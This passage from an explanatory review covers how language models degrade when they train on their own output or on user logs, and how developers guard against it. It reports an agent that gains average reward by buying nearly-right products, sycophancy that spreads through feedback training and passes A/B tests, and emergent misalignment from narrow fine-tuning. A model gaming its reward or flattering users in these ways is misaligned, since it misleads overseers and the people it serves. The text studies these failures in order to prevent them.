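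Researchers can separate these causes by asking the same questions at several points in a session, as OAKS does, and by putting tasks in random order, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did. They could also put irrelevant text of the same length before a question to measure how much of a decline comes from length.

### What clearing the context can repair

Starting a new conversation removes wrong assumptions, rejected proposals and the model's failed attempts from the context. The Decoder reports that Laban's team recommends asking the model to summarise all the user's requests and starting a new chat from that summary. How well this works depends heavily on the quality of the summary. In tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, an ordinary summary raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 54.7%, while a memory system that stored facts raised it to 56.5% and the complete rewritten request raised it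 to 73.9%.

Some systems automatically compact a long history, replacing it with a shorter version. In *MIRAGE* (2026), two small Qwen models that had deteriorated badly partly recovered after compaction, but a larger one kept declining.

Clearing the context also removes information the model needs. After ten minutes, MiniCPM-o 4.5 could repeat a fact from the start of the session 87% of the time with its full history, but only 46% of the time with a compressed history. A model that keeps only the last ten seconds has no access to the fact. Also, a user who is still working out what they want can't restart with a complete request.

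If the model still does worse than the original in a fresh context, the problem is in its weights, and the operator has to restore an earlier version or retrain it.

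## What happens over a long session when the model trains on its own output?

If a model with fixed weights goes wrong in a long session, the user can usually start again with a clean context. If the model also trains on its own output, a mistake can enter its weights, which it then uses to generate the next text it trains on. Luo and colleagues call this the closed loop. They studied it mainly in models that continued books on their own, without users, so their results are direct evidence about self-training but only indirect evidence about training on interaction logs.

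### Keeping or discarding each update

The main experiments use TTT-E2E, a form of test-time training introduced in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025). A TTT-E2E model can attend only to recent text (8,192 tokens in the smallest model), and it stores older information by changing some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. After every chunk of 1,024 tokens, it takes one gradient step that makes the tokens in that chunk more probable. Training includes the same kind of updates, so that the model starts from weights that work well once updated.

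In each of Luo and colleagues' 128,000-token streams, a model read about 8,000 tokens of a book, wrote 105 chunks of its own and was tested on 15 separate passages from later in the book. One copy of the model kept the update from every chunk. A second copy started from the same weights and opening, and also wrote text and attended to it, but discarded each update. After each test, the researchers restored the model's state from before the test so that the passage couldn't influence the rest of the stream.

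The tests measured loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of the passage, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The harm from keeping updates is

$$H=(L_{\text{last}}-L_{\text{first}})_{\text{keep}}-(L_{\text{last}}-L_{\text{first}})_{\text{discard}}$$

where $L_{\text{first}}$ and $L_{\text{last}}$ are the losses on the first and last test. A rise of $H$ nats divides the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token by $e^H$.

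| Model | Harm $H$ (nats) | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E, 125M | 3.01 | Divided by about 20 |
| TTT-E2E, 760M | 6.00 | Divided by about 400 |
| TTT-E2E, 3B | 0.40 | Divided by about 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, higher learning rate | 1.231 | Divided by about 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, lower learning rate | 0.026 | No clear change |

In the 125M model, the typical probability at the end of the stream was 3.4% if the model had discarded its updates and 0.17% if it had kept them. The harm was clearly above zero in all three TTT-E2E models, but the experiment used only six books, and the 95% interval for the 125M model runs from 1.86 to 4.20 nats. The results also don't show how harm changes with model size, because the 760M model did worst and the 3B model had a different training history.

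The researchers also used Adam, a standard optimisation method, to update some of the existing weights of Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model without TTT-E2E's special training. At the lower learning rate, which makes each step a tenth as large, the 95% interval for the harm included zero. At the higher rate, the same updates lowered the loss by 0.168 nats when the model trained on real text, so that rate was not simply too high to be useful.

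A short test would have missed the problem. The TTT-E2E paper reports an earlier test of self-training on about 8,000 generated tokens after an opening of the same length. A separate language model could predict the resulting text better than text from a standard transformer, and the roughly 20 samples that were read looked reasonable. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the two copies also stayed close over that many generated tokens, which allow for only about eight updates. The gap between the copies opened later and grew as updates accumulated.

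### Separating the causes

Most of the harm came from the feedback loop, not from the quality of the generated text. Luo and colleagues tested this by having a frozen copy with the original weights write every chunk, while a second model trained on those chunks and took the tests. The second model still updated after every chunk, but its updates no longer affected what it would train on next. Its loss ended only 0.052 nats above the comparison at 125M and 0.073 at 760M, which means that breaking the loop removed 98.3% and 98.8% of the harm, respectively.

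In a matched experiment with the 125M model, the updated weights moved least in the closed loop, by 0.9% of their original size, compared with 1.4% with the frozen writer and 1.8% when the model trained on a real book. The model whose weights moved furthest also predicted best, with a final loss 0.35 nats below that of the copy that discarded its updates on generated text, so the problem wasn't simply that the weights had moved too far, either.

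By the end of the closed loop, the text was almost entirely repetitive. Repetitive text in the context can hurt predictions even if the weights never change, so the researchers saved the degraded streams and replayed them to models that had adapted to different books. Reading a stream without updating raised the loss by 1.606 nats, and reading it while updating raised it by 3.874. The difference of 2.268 nats is the harm stored in the weights, enough to divide the typical probability by almost ten. A clean context should remove the 1.606 nats but not the harm in the weights. In the 3B model, updating on the replayed text added 0.193 nats.

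The researchers also tested single updates by copying a 125M model just before it processed a generated chunk. One copy kept the update from that chunk and the other discarded it. Keeping the update made the chunk easier to predict but the next passage of the real book harder to predict. The table shows how much the loss on that real passage rose, depending on what the model had done with its earlier updates.

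| Loss added by one update (nats) | Chunk 1 | Chunk 33 | Chunk 65 | Chunk 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept all earlier updates | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.113 |
| Discarded earlier updates on generated text | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Trained on the frozen copy's text | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The harm done by each update rose almost twentyfold in the closed loop and stayed tiny in the other conditions. Late in the session, both the model's state and the text it was writing had changed, so the table doesn't show which change made these updates so harmful.

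The directions of the gradients help explain why an update that fits one text can harm another. If $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights and $g_{\text{real}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the real passage, the loss on that passage changes by approximately

$$g_{\text{real}}^{\top}\,\Delta W$$

The update moves the weights roughly against the gradient of the loss on the generated chunk, so it raises the loss on a real passage when that passage's gradient points in the opposing direction. An estimate based on this relationship ranked updates by their measured harm fairly well, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.79. The gradients for generated and real text tended to oppose each other after a closed loop, but were almost unrelated if the model had discarded its earlier updates. A developer can't calculate the estimate from generated text alone, because $g_{\text{real}}$ requires a real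 passage.

### Why a model's own samples change it

It may seem odd that a model learns anything from text it wrote itself. Suppose it samples the next token from its full distribution $p$ and then takes a small step to make that token more probable. On average, such steps cancel out, just as a constant added to every reward has no effect on the policy gradient. But language models usually sample from a shortened list. Luo and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If $A$ is the set of tokens on the list, the average step becomes proportional to

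$$\nabla\log\sum_{x\in A}p(x)$$

If the model samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, training on its own output moves probability from the discarded tokens to the ones it kept. At the next update, the same 95% rule applies to a narrower distribution.

Sampling from the full distribution reduced the final gap in the 125M model from 3.01 to 1.45 nats. However, the loss was rising faster at the end of the stream than with any other sampling method tested, so a longer stream might have removed the advantage. The calculation assumes very small steps and a fixed context, but real steps are larger, and a chance shift in the weights can affect all the later text.

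A penalty on repeated tokens worked better, leaving a gap of 0.88 nats. It slowed the decline but didn't identify which updates would be harmful.

### A few sequences cause most of the damage

The harm from late updates varies widely, so the average doesn't describe a typical update. Luo and colleagues took passages from seven points in each of 24 generated sequences and replayed every passage to three models, with and without updates. At the first point, updating on a passage added an average of 0.044 nats, and the median was almost the same. At the last point, the average was 0.751 nats but the median was 0.006.

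Only 12 of the 72 comparisons at the last point showed harm above 0.5 nats. All 12 came from four sequences, each of which harmed all three models. Once a sequence had become this harmful to a model, its later passages stayed harmful to that model too.

A developer who inspected a typical session could therefore conclude that the updates were safe, even though one session in six did serious damage. Repetition isn't a reliable sign of a harmful sequence, because almost all of the closed-loop text in the matched experiment had become repetitive by the end.

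### Interrupting the loop with real text

Real text can stop the decline if it arrives often enough. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced some of the 105 generated chunks with chunks from a real book, and the model kept every update. This experiment needed longer books, for which the harm was 1.19 nats without any replacements.

| Real chunks out of 105 | Longest run of generated chunks | Harm remaining |
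|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 100% |
| 5, evenly spaced | 17 | 87% |
| 11, evenly spaced | 8 | 37% |
| 21, evenly spaced | 4 | 7% |
| 33, evenly spaced | 3 | 6% |
| 33, in bursts | 12 | 60% |

The longest uninterrupted run of generated text predicts the harm better than the total amount of real text. When the 33 real chunks arrived in bursts, the harm was between that of the streams with generated runs of 8 and 17 chunks, although the bursty stream contained at least three times as much real text as either of them.

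Putting real text in the context reduces the harm from training on the model's own output, even if the model doesn't train on the real text. In a comparison using 16 books, inserting real passages this way cut the harm by 52%. The passages presumably improved what the model wrote next, and therefore its training data.

### Resets and smaller updates

An operator can also reset the weights to their starting values at regular intervals. Resetting after every eight chunks cut the final gap in the 125M model from 3.01 to 0.175 nats. Resetting after every 32 chunks left a gap of 1.92 nats, because 32 chunks was long enough for the loop to cause most of the degradation.

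But resets also erase useful learning. On streams of real text, a model that reset every eight chunks kept only 44% of the benefit of updating. The full benefit was small, at 0.085 nats in this test and 0.034 in another, so one bad closed loop could cancel the gains from many good streams.

Smaller updates offered a worse trade-off than frequent resets. On a different set of books, updates one sixteenth of the normal size kept about 45% of the benefit on real text, much like the resets, but left about a third of the harm, compared with 6% for the resets. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, try to preserve more of the learning in image classifiers by resetting only some layers, and only when the risk of collapse seems high.

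### Testing an update before keeping it

Luo and colleagues propose a rule called Settlement, which accepts an update only if it doesn't worsen prediction on independent real text. The model first applies the update to a temporary copy of its weights. It then compares the two versions on a real passage $q$ that played no part in the update:

$$A=L(q;W)-L(q;W+\delta)$$

Here $W$ is the current weights and $\delta$ is the proposed change. The model keeps the change if $A$ is zero or positive.

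With this rule, the final gap was 0.07 nats in the 125M model and −0.02 in the 760M model, and neither was clearly different from zero. Settlement kept the gap small mainly by rejecting updates. On generated text, it accepted 22 of 936 updates at 125M and 18 of 312 at 760M. A rule that rejected every update would have done about as well on these streams. But on streams of real text, Settlement accepted 89 of 113 updates, and the model learned slightly more than one that kept every update (0.053 nats compared with 0.045).

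Updates that pass testing separately can still harm the model when combined. One variant tested each of 113 updates against the same starting weights, accepted them all, and then added them together. The result was 1.093 nats worse on real text than making no updates. Settlement avoids this by testing each update on top of the ones already accepted. A developer who merges several separately tested adapters might run into the same problem.

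If the operator knows which text the model wrote, it is simpler to train only on the rest. This did slightly better than Settlement when the labels separating real from generated text were correct. Settlement had a clear advantage only when at least 39% of the labels were wrong. But an agent that learns from its own actions can't filter this way, because all of its training data is its own output.

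### Agents that train on their own actions

Luo and colleagues tested this case in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. They trained an adapter for Qwen3-4B on the model's own actions from 900 episodes, then tested it on 150 shopping goals. For Settlement, the independent test was the agent's average reward on ten other episodes.

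| Method | Average reward | Exact success |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.331 | 16.0% |
| Keep every update | 0.436 | 10.5% |
| Train on a frozen model's actions | 0.372 | 18.0% |
| Settlement | 0.382 | 18.5% |

The agent that kept every update got the highest average reward, but it bought products that matched the whole description least often. WebShop gives partial credit, so the agent evidently got better at buying products that were nearly right. A developer who monitored only the average reward would have judged the closed loop the best of the four methods.

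Settlement accepted 10 of 180 batches of updates and beat the closed loop on exact success in all five runs. Its advantage over making no updates is less certain, because the same shopping goals could appear in both the acceptance tests and the final test.

In ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks by typing commands, the closed loop sometimes left the agent unable to complete any tasks. Qwen3.8-27B worked through 274 tasks, with any updates carrying over from one task to the next. The benchmark classes the last 134 tasks as "unseen". Without updates, the agent completed 86.8% of these. When it kept every update, it completed none of them in two of three runs, and halving the size of the updates didn't change this. With Settlement, it completed between 88.1% and 94.0%. Over all 274 tasks, though, Settlement averaged only one or two percentage points more than the agent without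 updates, and three runs are too few to show a reliable gain.

### Short episodes with a fresh adapter

In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) got better results from self-training on the same benchmark, but they gave the agent a new adapter for each task. Their method, agentic test-time training (aTTT), updates the adapter every five steps, training it on the agent's latest message, the latest observation from the environment, or a summary of progress so far.

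aTTT is meant to fix a common failure of agents with fixed weights. In one task, Qwen3.5-9B had to put two bars of soap in a bin. Without updates, it spent 42 steps picking up the soap and putting it back on the counter, and never went to the bin. With aTTT, it took the same first eight steps, then carried the soap to the bin and finished after 14.

Training on a stuck agent's messages can also reinforce the behaviour that keeps it stuck. Failed episodes showed an early and lasting rise in repetition between one training text and the next. aTTT therefore gives less weight to repeated material. If a token belongs to a three-token sequence that has already appeared $f$ times in earlier training text, its weight in the loss is

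$$w=\max\left(0.05,\ \frac{1}{1+f}\right)$$

A new token has a weight of 1, and a token in a phrase that has appeared three times before has a weight of 0.25. The agent can still learn the name of a new object in an otherwise familiar sentence.

| Success in ALFWorld (%) | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 1.9 | 22.4 | 50.7 |
| Training on own messages, no weighting | 2.1 | 22.1 | 53.1 |
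| Training on own messages, with weighting | 3.6 | 24.3 | 55.7 |

The standard errors are mostly between one and two points, so the separate benefit of weighting is uncertain in this table. But weighting gave a higher average for all three models and all three kinds of training text. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, aTTT raised the success rate from 35.6% to 38.4% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 57.8% to 62.7% for Qwen3.5-27B. Putting the same summaries in the context didn't help Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, where it scored 49.3% with them.

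Even without weighting, self-training didn't cause a collapse in these experiments. An ALFWorld episode lasts at most 50 steps, which allows about ten updates before the operator discards the adapter. The environment also responds to every action, so outside information keeps entering the context. But unweighted updates moved the agent much further from the original model in failed episodes, with a KL divergence above 2.0, compared with less than 0.5 for aTTT.

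Weighting by repetition reduced the harm from 2.89 to 1.56 nats on Luo and colleagues' long book streams. The method therefore seems useful for a short episode but insufficient for a long stream without resets.

### Self-training on images and answers

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, found no collapse in an experiment with images. They tested methods that adapt an image classifier to corrupted pictures without correct labels. One of these methods, TENT, trains the classifier to be more confident in its own predictions. They ran TENT on 256 consecutive batches without a reset, changing the type of corruption every 32 batches. Accuracy on noisy images was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% when noisy images returned after 160 batches of other corruptions.

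This is consistent with the results for text, because a classifier's predictions don't affect which image comes next. The stream resembles the experiment with a frozen writer, in which self-training also did little harm. But TENT still learns from its own guesses, which can be enough to make it collapse on a longer or harder stream. Lim and colleagues tested a related method, ETA, on long streams of images with gradually changing corruptions. ETA raised accuracy from 33.9% to 43.2% on the easiest streams but lowered it from 1.27% to 0.32% on the hardest, where the classifier ended up assigning almost every image to a few categories.

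Language models can also learn from their own guesses by answering a question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right on 60% of attempts. The majority of 33 attempts will then be wrong about 12% of the time. If the model is right on only 40% of attempts, the majority will be wrong about 88% of the time, and more attempts will raise that figure. Training on the majority answer then makes the wrong answer more common, and the growing agreement looks like progress.

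New outside material also doesn't prevent ordinary forgetting. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model received a series of passages, wrote its own training text about each one and updated its weights. Its performance on earlier passages gradually declined as it learned new ones.

### From generated streams to user logs

An interaction log differs from these streams because users choose the requests and react to the answers. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that users' choices can still drive a training loop towards a single kind of output. In the paper's model, users pick one of several outputs, the developer trains the next version on the chosen outputs, and exposure to these gradually changes what users like.

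A simplified case with constant preferences shows how this works. Suppose an assistant uses two styles equally often, and users who see both choose style A 60% of the time. If each new version trains only on the chosen answers, and $p$ is the share in style A, the next share is

$$p'=p^2+2p(1-p)\times0.6$$

Suppose a model answers in style A or style B, each user picks one of two answers, and the model is retrained on the picks. If both styles start at 50% and users choose A in 60% of the pairs that contain both, A's share rises to 55% after one round and 89% after ten, and A eventually displaces B. If half of the training data instead comes from a fixed reference set with equal shares of both styles, A's share settles at about 55%. Wei and colleagues prove more generally that enough reference data leads to a single stable outcome, even when users' preferences change.

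Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, ran a loop closer to a series of releases. They had Llama 3.1 8B continue news articles and trained each version on the previous version's continuations. They assumed, rather than observed in logs, that dissatisfied readers would leave, and imitated this by reducing the share of left-leaning articles in each round. After three rounds, the share of continuations that a classifier labelled right-leaning had risen from 56% to 71%. It rose only to 60% when they trained on real continuations instead, so most of the shift came from training on generated text. The text quality score fell from 2.54 to 2.25 out of 3, and accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 58.2% to 56.5%.

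The results of Luo and colleagues would carry over to a deployed assistant only if, among other conditions, the updates made the assistant's own words more probable whatever the user thought of them. Supervised fine-tuning on all logged answers does this, but Cursor's method for Tab doesn't, because it makes rejected suggestions less probable. In an experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a model trained on its own answers for 1,500 interactions without losing the preferences it had learned, but a simulated user commented on those answers throughout.

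The updated assistant would also have to write most of its next training data, with little independent text in between. Users' messages regularly break up the assistant's output, which is encouraging, but most methods use those messages only as context and train only on the assistant's words. In the book streams, having the model read real text without training on it removed only about half of the harm. Users' messages may also be less independent than book passages, since people often respond to what the assistant has just written.

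Finally, the updates would have to accumulate for a long time without a reset or an independent test. Cursor's Composer has to pass evaluations before each release, and every update draws on many users, so a few degenerate conversations should have little influence. An adapter that learns from one user is at greater risk, because a single bad sequence could make up much of its training data. The risk is greatest if the adapter trains on every answer, never resets, and is redeployed without being tested on text from outside the loop.

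## How can wrong lessons be kept out of the weights?

A developer can remove misleading reactions from the log before training, change what the model learns from the rest, or test the new weights and undo a bad update. Each safeguard assumes certain differences between users' mistakes and their useful feedback, and several of these assumptions hold better in experiments than in real logs.

### Sorting the log before training

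*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduced UNO, which sorts conversations by how predictable the user's feedback was. A language model first discards conversations without usable feedback and turns the rest into short rules. In one example, a user asked for a news report about a neuroscience paper, then asked for a comparison with an earlier study and an explanation of a technical term. The model wrote a rule for each request and revised the report to follow them. The old and new reports then formed a pair for DPO.

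UNO next groups conversations with similar requests and rules. For each request, the model predicts the rules without seeing the user's feedback, and a smaller model measures the distance between the predicted and actual rules on a scale from 0 to 1, which Wang and colleagues call the cognitive gap. If a group's average gap is below 0.45, UNO trains an adapter to answer such requests directly. If it is larger, UNO trains a critic, an adapter that predicts what users would complain about. The original model then drafts an answer and revises it using the critic's suggestions, so logs from these groups never directly change the weights that produce the answer.

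The method relies on noise being random and therefore hard to predict. If half of the feedback is useful and the rest is noise, and the gap is small for 60% of the useful feedback but only 6% of the noise, then noise makes up 9% of the small-gap feedback. Wang and colleagues assume that the model cannot distinguish valuable new information from noise when the gap is very large.

But users' mistakes are often easy to predict. If someone complains about a correct refusal, the complaint yields the rule "do what the user asked", which the model could easily have predicted, so UNO would treat the complaint as safe to learn from. The Lisbon user's valid correction could have a larger gap, because the original request didn't show which date format the user wanted.

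The evidence for the gap is also limited. In the main experiment with Qwen3-8B, UNO formed only 12 groups, and six were unsuitable for direct training. UNO used the gap to identify four of these before training. This avoided 53% to 78% of the training on three kinds of task and none on the fourth. It didn't improve the final answers, because a test after training would have caught the same failures.

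RiCL, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback*, instead checks whether feedback agrees with what a second model has learned from the rest of the stream. The task is to name the relation between two things in a sentence, and a simulated person supplies a label that is sometimes wrong. The second model, called a purifier, gives every possible label a score $z$. Its confidence in the person's label $y$ is

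$$z_y-\max_{c\neq y}z_c$$

Suppose the sentence is about Marie Curie and Warsaw, and the purifier scores "place of birth" at 6, "employer" at 2, and every other label lower. If the person chose "place of birth", the confidence is 4 and RiCL classifies the label as clean. If the person chose "employer", the confidence is −4 and RiCL classifies it as noisy. RiCL repeats the check after the purifier has learned more and discards examples whose classification has changed.

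The main model learns to prefer the clean labels to plausible alternatives. It uses the noisy examples only to learn that slightly reworded copies of a sentence have similar meanings, so their doubtful labels have no influence.

When 20% of the labels were wrong, RiCL averaged 82.70% accuracy after ten tasks on the Tacred dataset, compared with 74.31% for the best competing method. Even with half of the labels wrong, it scored 73.95%. Removing the purifier raised average forgetting from 1.69 to 6.82 points but lowered accuracy only from 82.70% to 81.16%, so RiCL's other parts must account for much of its lead. Each run took about 30 hours on two graphics processors.

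The wrong labels in these tests were random. If most users make the same mistake, the purifier can learn the mistake and classify correct feedback as noise. It could also reject valid minority preferences, such as a request for day-first dates in a log mostly from Chicago. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RiCL may not handle biased or context-dependent errors.

A developer can also give doubtful feedback less weight instead of discarding it. *ToolRec* (2026) does this for suggested queries in OPPO's phone assistant, which has over 150 million monthly users. It weights each example in KTO training using evidence about both the user and the system.

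### Silence and options that users never saw

A log of recommendations contains reactions only to the items users were shown, and often the most common outcome is no reaction. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let Bandit Feedback Pull Continual LLM-Recommender Updates Off Target*, studied language models that recommend an item from a list. They first trained a model with ordinary GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for repeating an item the user had clicked and −1 for repeating one the user had ignored. After several rounds of updates, the model was repeating clicked items about 60% of the time and had almost stopped recommending ignored ones. But users may ignore a good recommendation because they are busy or don't notice it.

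A method called ABPO adds the item from the log to each group of new recommendations when calculating the average reward. If the user clicked the logged item and one of three new recommendations repeats it, the three rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the repeated item has an advantage of 0.67 before GRPO rescales it. Including the logged item raises the average to 0.5 and lowers the advantage to 0.5. If the user had ignored the item, the same calculation would shrink the penalty for repeating it. ABPO therefore learns more cautiously from both clicked and ignored items.

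ABPO also uses importance sampling to set the logged item's influence. When the user didn't respond, it adds a reward for the model's confidence in its own recommendation, which reduces the penalty. This reward is the least convincing part of the method, because a model can be confidently wrong about what a user wants. Still, it improved accuracy in many of the tests.

Items the user never saw get a matching reward of 0. This tends to be below the group's average after a click and above it after silence, so the update still involves a guess about those items.

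In tests with simulated feedback, leaving the model alone was often better than updating it carelessly. Before any update, one grocery recommender included the right product in its top five 27.9% of the time. Updating it with ABPO raised this to 31.7%, but three other methods lowered it to between 18.9% and 24.3%.

Kim and colleagues then tested ABPO in a live service from February to April 2026. Users clicked on 7.23% of its recommendations in February, 7.48% in March and 7.62% in April, compared with 7.1% each month for a conventional model that the company regularly retrained. Ordinary GRPO stayed below 4.6%. However, the company gave more traffic to versions that had done well in earlier tests, and clicks don't measure whether people were satisfied with what they found.

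ABPO would be difficult to use for chat. It needs a list of possible items and the probability that the old system would show each one. An assistant can write so many answers that a new one would almost never match the logged one.

### Teaching the model what doesn't matter

Removing noise doesn't remove a spurious correlation in honest feedback. In the earlier example about summaries, the correlation could exist even if every thank-you was sincere. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature. A developer could delete the summary from an answer and add both versions to the training data, with each version winning half the time. The summary then no longer helps the model predict which answer wins.

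Ties are most useful when the model already has a preference that it shouldn't have. In DPO, the margin $m$ measures how much more the model favours one answer than the other, relative to the original model. The predicted chance that the favoured answer wins is

$$\sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

If $m=2$ for the version with the summary, the model predicts that this version will win 88% of the time. A tie counts as winning half the time, so training on one reduces the margin. This correction is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, which is 0.76 when $m=2$, 0.10 when $m=0.2$ and zero when the model has no preference. Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the original data, find the ties with the largest margins, and train a new model with those ties included.

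They tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on data with a misleading correlation, then reversing that correlation in the test. In one task, the better hotel depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but irrelevant details such as the building's age also predicted the right choice during training. The model got 74.6% of the test right with 500 ties chosen at random and 92.1% with the 500 ties that had the largest margins. In another task, safe responses usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones during training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 59.3% with random ties and 68.4% with selected ones.

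The method requires the developer to know which feature is irrelevant. Meta could have created pairs of responses with and without "bye", but only after its staff had noticed the unwanted goodbyes. The developer also has to change the feature without changing the answer's quality. Deleting a summary may not harm a short answer but may make a long one harder to use, and the order of day and month matters only to some users. Moya and colleagues tested the method on controlled tasks and haven't shown that it works on natural preference data.

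*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the feature automatically. The method, GRASP, looks for a change that training makes repeatedly and strongly. Suppose there are 100 training examples, ten on each of ten subjects, all with the same sarcastic tone. Each example pushes the weights one unit towards sarcasm and one unit towards its own subject. The pushes add up to 100 units for sarcasm but only ten for each subject, so sarcasm is the largest single change.

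GRASP first trains an ordinary LoRA adapter. For each weight matrix, it finds the strongest direction of change, described by two vectors $u$ and $v$, and then discards the adapter. It trains a new one from the beginning, but removes that direction from every gradient $g$:

$$g'=g-\langle g,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}$$

The term in angle brackets measures how much of the gradient lies in the unwanted direction. The model keeps whatever it had already learned about the feature, but training no longer adds to it. For example, a security assistant could still recognise how an attacker thinks without learning to adopt an attacker's attitude.

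Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on data that causes emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code with GRASP showed no measured misalignment and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misalignment to about a fifth. In a third experiment, training on financial advice from Reddit made a model more right-wing on unrelated political questions, and GRASP reduced this shift by more than half. GRASP requires a second training run.

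The theory behind GRASP assumes that the spurious feature pushes the weights in a consistent direction, that the task is varied, and that the spurious push is much stronger than the task's. A feature can push strongly if the original model gives it a low probability. For instance, an ordinary coding assistant would give a low probability to the idea that every program comes from somebody hiding malicious code.

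Many spurious features in chat logs are things models already write, such as summaries, cheerful remarks and polite agreement, so training may change these habits without unusually large gradients. A log also mixes many users and tasks, which may not share a single tone. If the strongest change is the skill the developer wants to teach, GRASP will remove part of that skill instead. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction before deciding whether to remove it, which again requires someone to recognise the problem.

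### Staying close to an earlier model

A developer who can't identify the spurious feature can still limit how much training changes the model. A common method subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a constant $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from an earlier model. In the idealised model of Shapira and colleagues, $\lambda$ is the inverse of $\beta$, so a stronger penalty slows the spread of sycophancy. If 1% of answers flatter the user and flattery gets 0.5 more reward, training with $\lambda=1$ multiplies the odds of flattery by about 1.65, and its frequency rises only to 1.6%. But the penalty would hold back a useful correction just as much if it had the same starting frequency and reward. Lowering the weight on a doubtful reward, as Meta did with predicted hearts, is more selective.

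The choice of which earlier model to use as the reference also matters. If every update in the example uses the original release, flattery stays at 1.6% of answers for as long as the reward stays the same. If every update uses its immediate predecessor, the total change has no limit. The odds of flattery are multiplied by 1.65 each time, and after ten updates 60% of answers contain it.

But a fixed reference can hold a model to outdated preferences. *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems* (2025) uses a penalty to keep each new adapter close to the most recent frozen one. This worked better on real recommendation data than updating one adapter without the penalty or accumulating adapters over time. Which reference is better depends on whether a change in the log reflects a change in what users want, and the penalty can't determine that. An operator can at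 least measure how far the model has moved from both the previous version and the last thoroughly reviewed one. Mixing in older examples from a replay buffer also limits change, but it can preserve old mistakes.

### Testing and undoing an update

UNO tests an adapter on conversations that were not used to train it. The original model scores its own answers and the adapter's, using the rules extracted from users' feedback. UNO keeps the adapter only if the adapter wins more than 53% of comparisons, and otherwise trains a critic. The table compares this test with other ways of deciding which adapters to keep. The scores are comparable only within a column.

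| Qwen3-8B | Short requests, long answers | Short requests, short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.43 | 72.35 |
| UNO, keeping the last version of each adapter | 69.15 | 71.76 |
| UNO, choosing by how well the adapter predicts preferred answers | 71.13 | 72.97 |
| UNO, choosing by judged answers | 77.09 | 76.26 |

Using the last version without testing it made the model worse than it had been before learning. Testing complete answers also worked better than measuring how well the adapter predicted answers the developer had already chosen. UNO's critics made answers take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average.

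These figures come from simulated users. UNO also outperformed the other methods when trained on 1,200 real conversations, but the scores in that test came from the reward model that Peng and colleagues had trained on users' reactions. That model may share some of those users' biases.

A held-out test has a similar weakness if it comes from the same log. In the summary example, a random tenth of the conversations would contain the same link between summaries and thanks as the rest, so a model that had learned to add summaries would pass. UNO's judge also uses the users' feedback as its main standard. To catch this kind of mistake, the developer needs evidence from elsewhere, such as software tests, expert judgments or examples in which the suspected correlation is reversed. The Settlement rule likewise tests each update on independent text.

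Testing a new model by replaying old conversations can be misleading too. tianpan.co's *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation* (2026), a personal blog post, describes a team that almost rejected an upgrade after such a test. The logged users were replying to a different model's answers, as in the training data of Jin and colleagues. If a new model got the Lisbon user's date right at the first attempt, the logged complaint might lead it to swap the numbers and make the date wrong. The post is only an anecdote, but any such replay has this problem. A developer can avoid it by replaying only the first request or by using new conversations.

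A staged release gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users before everyone gets it. The operator can see how users respond to the new version's answers, and fewer people are exposed if something goes wrong. But comparing this group with users of the old version catches only the problems that the operator measures. For example, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did well in A/B tests.

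If a problem appears later, the operator can restore an earlier version of the weights. This also removes anything useful the model has learned since that version, and it leaves the logs unchanged. If the faulty model flattered users for a week, its answers and the users' reactions will still be in the logs at the next round of training. The operator needs to record which version produced each answer in order to exclude the affected conversations.

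A selective reset, like the one that Lim and colleagues use for image classifiers, keeps more of what the model has learned. To estimate the risk of collapse, they first average the classifier's predictions over a batch of images, giving each category $c$ a probability $\hat p_c$, and then calculate

$$C=\sum_c \hat p_c\log\hat p_c$$

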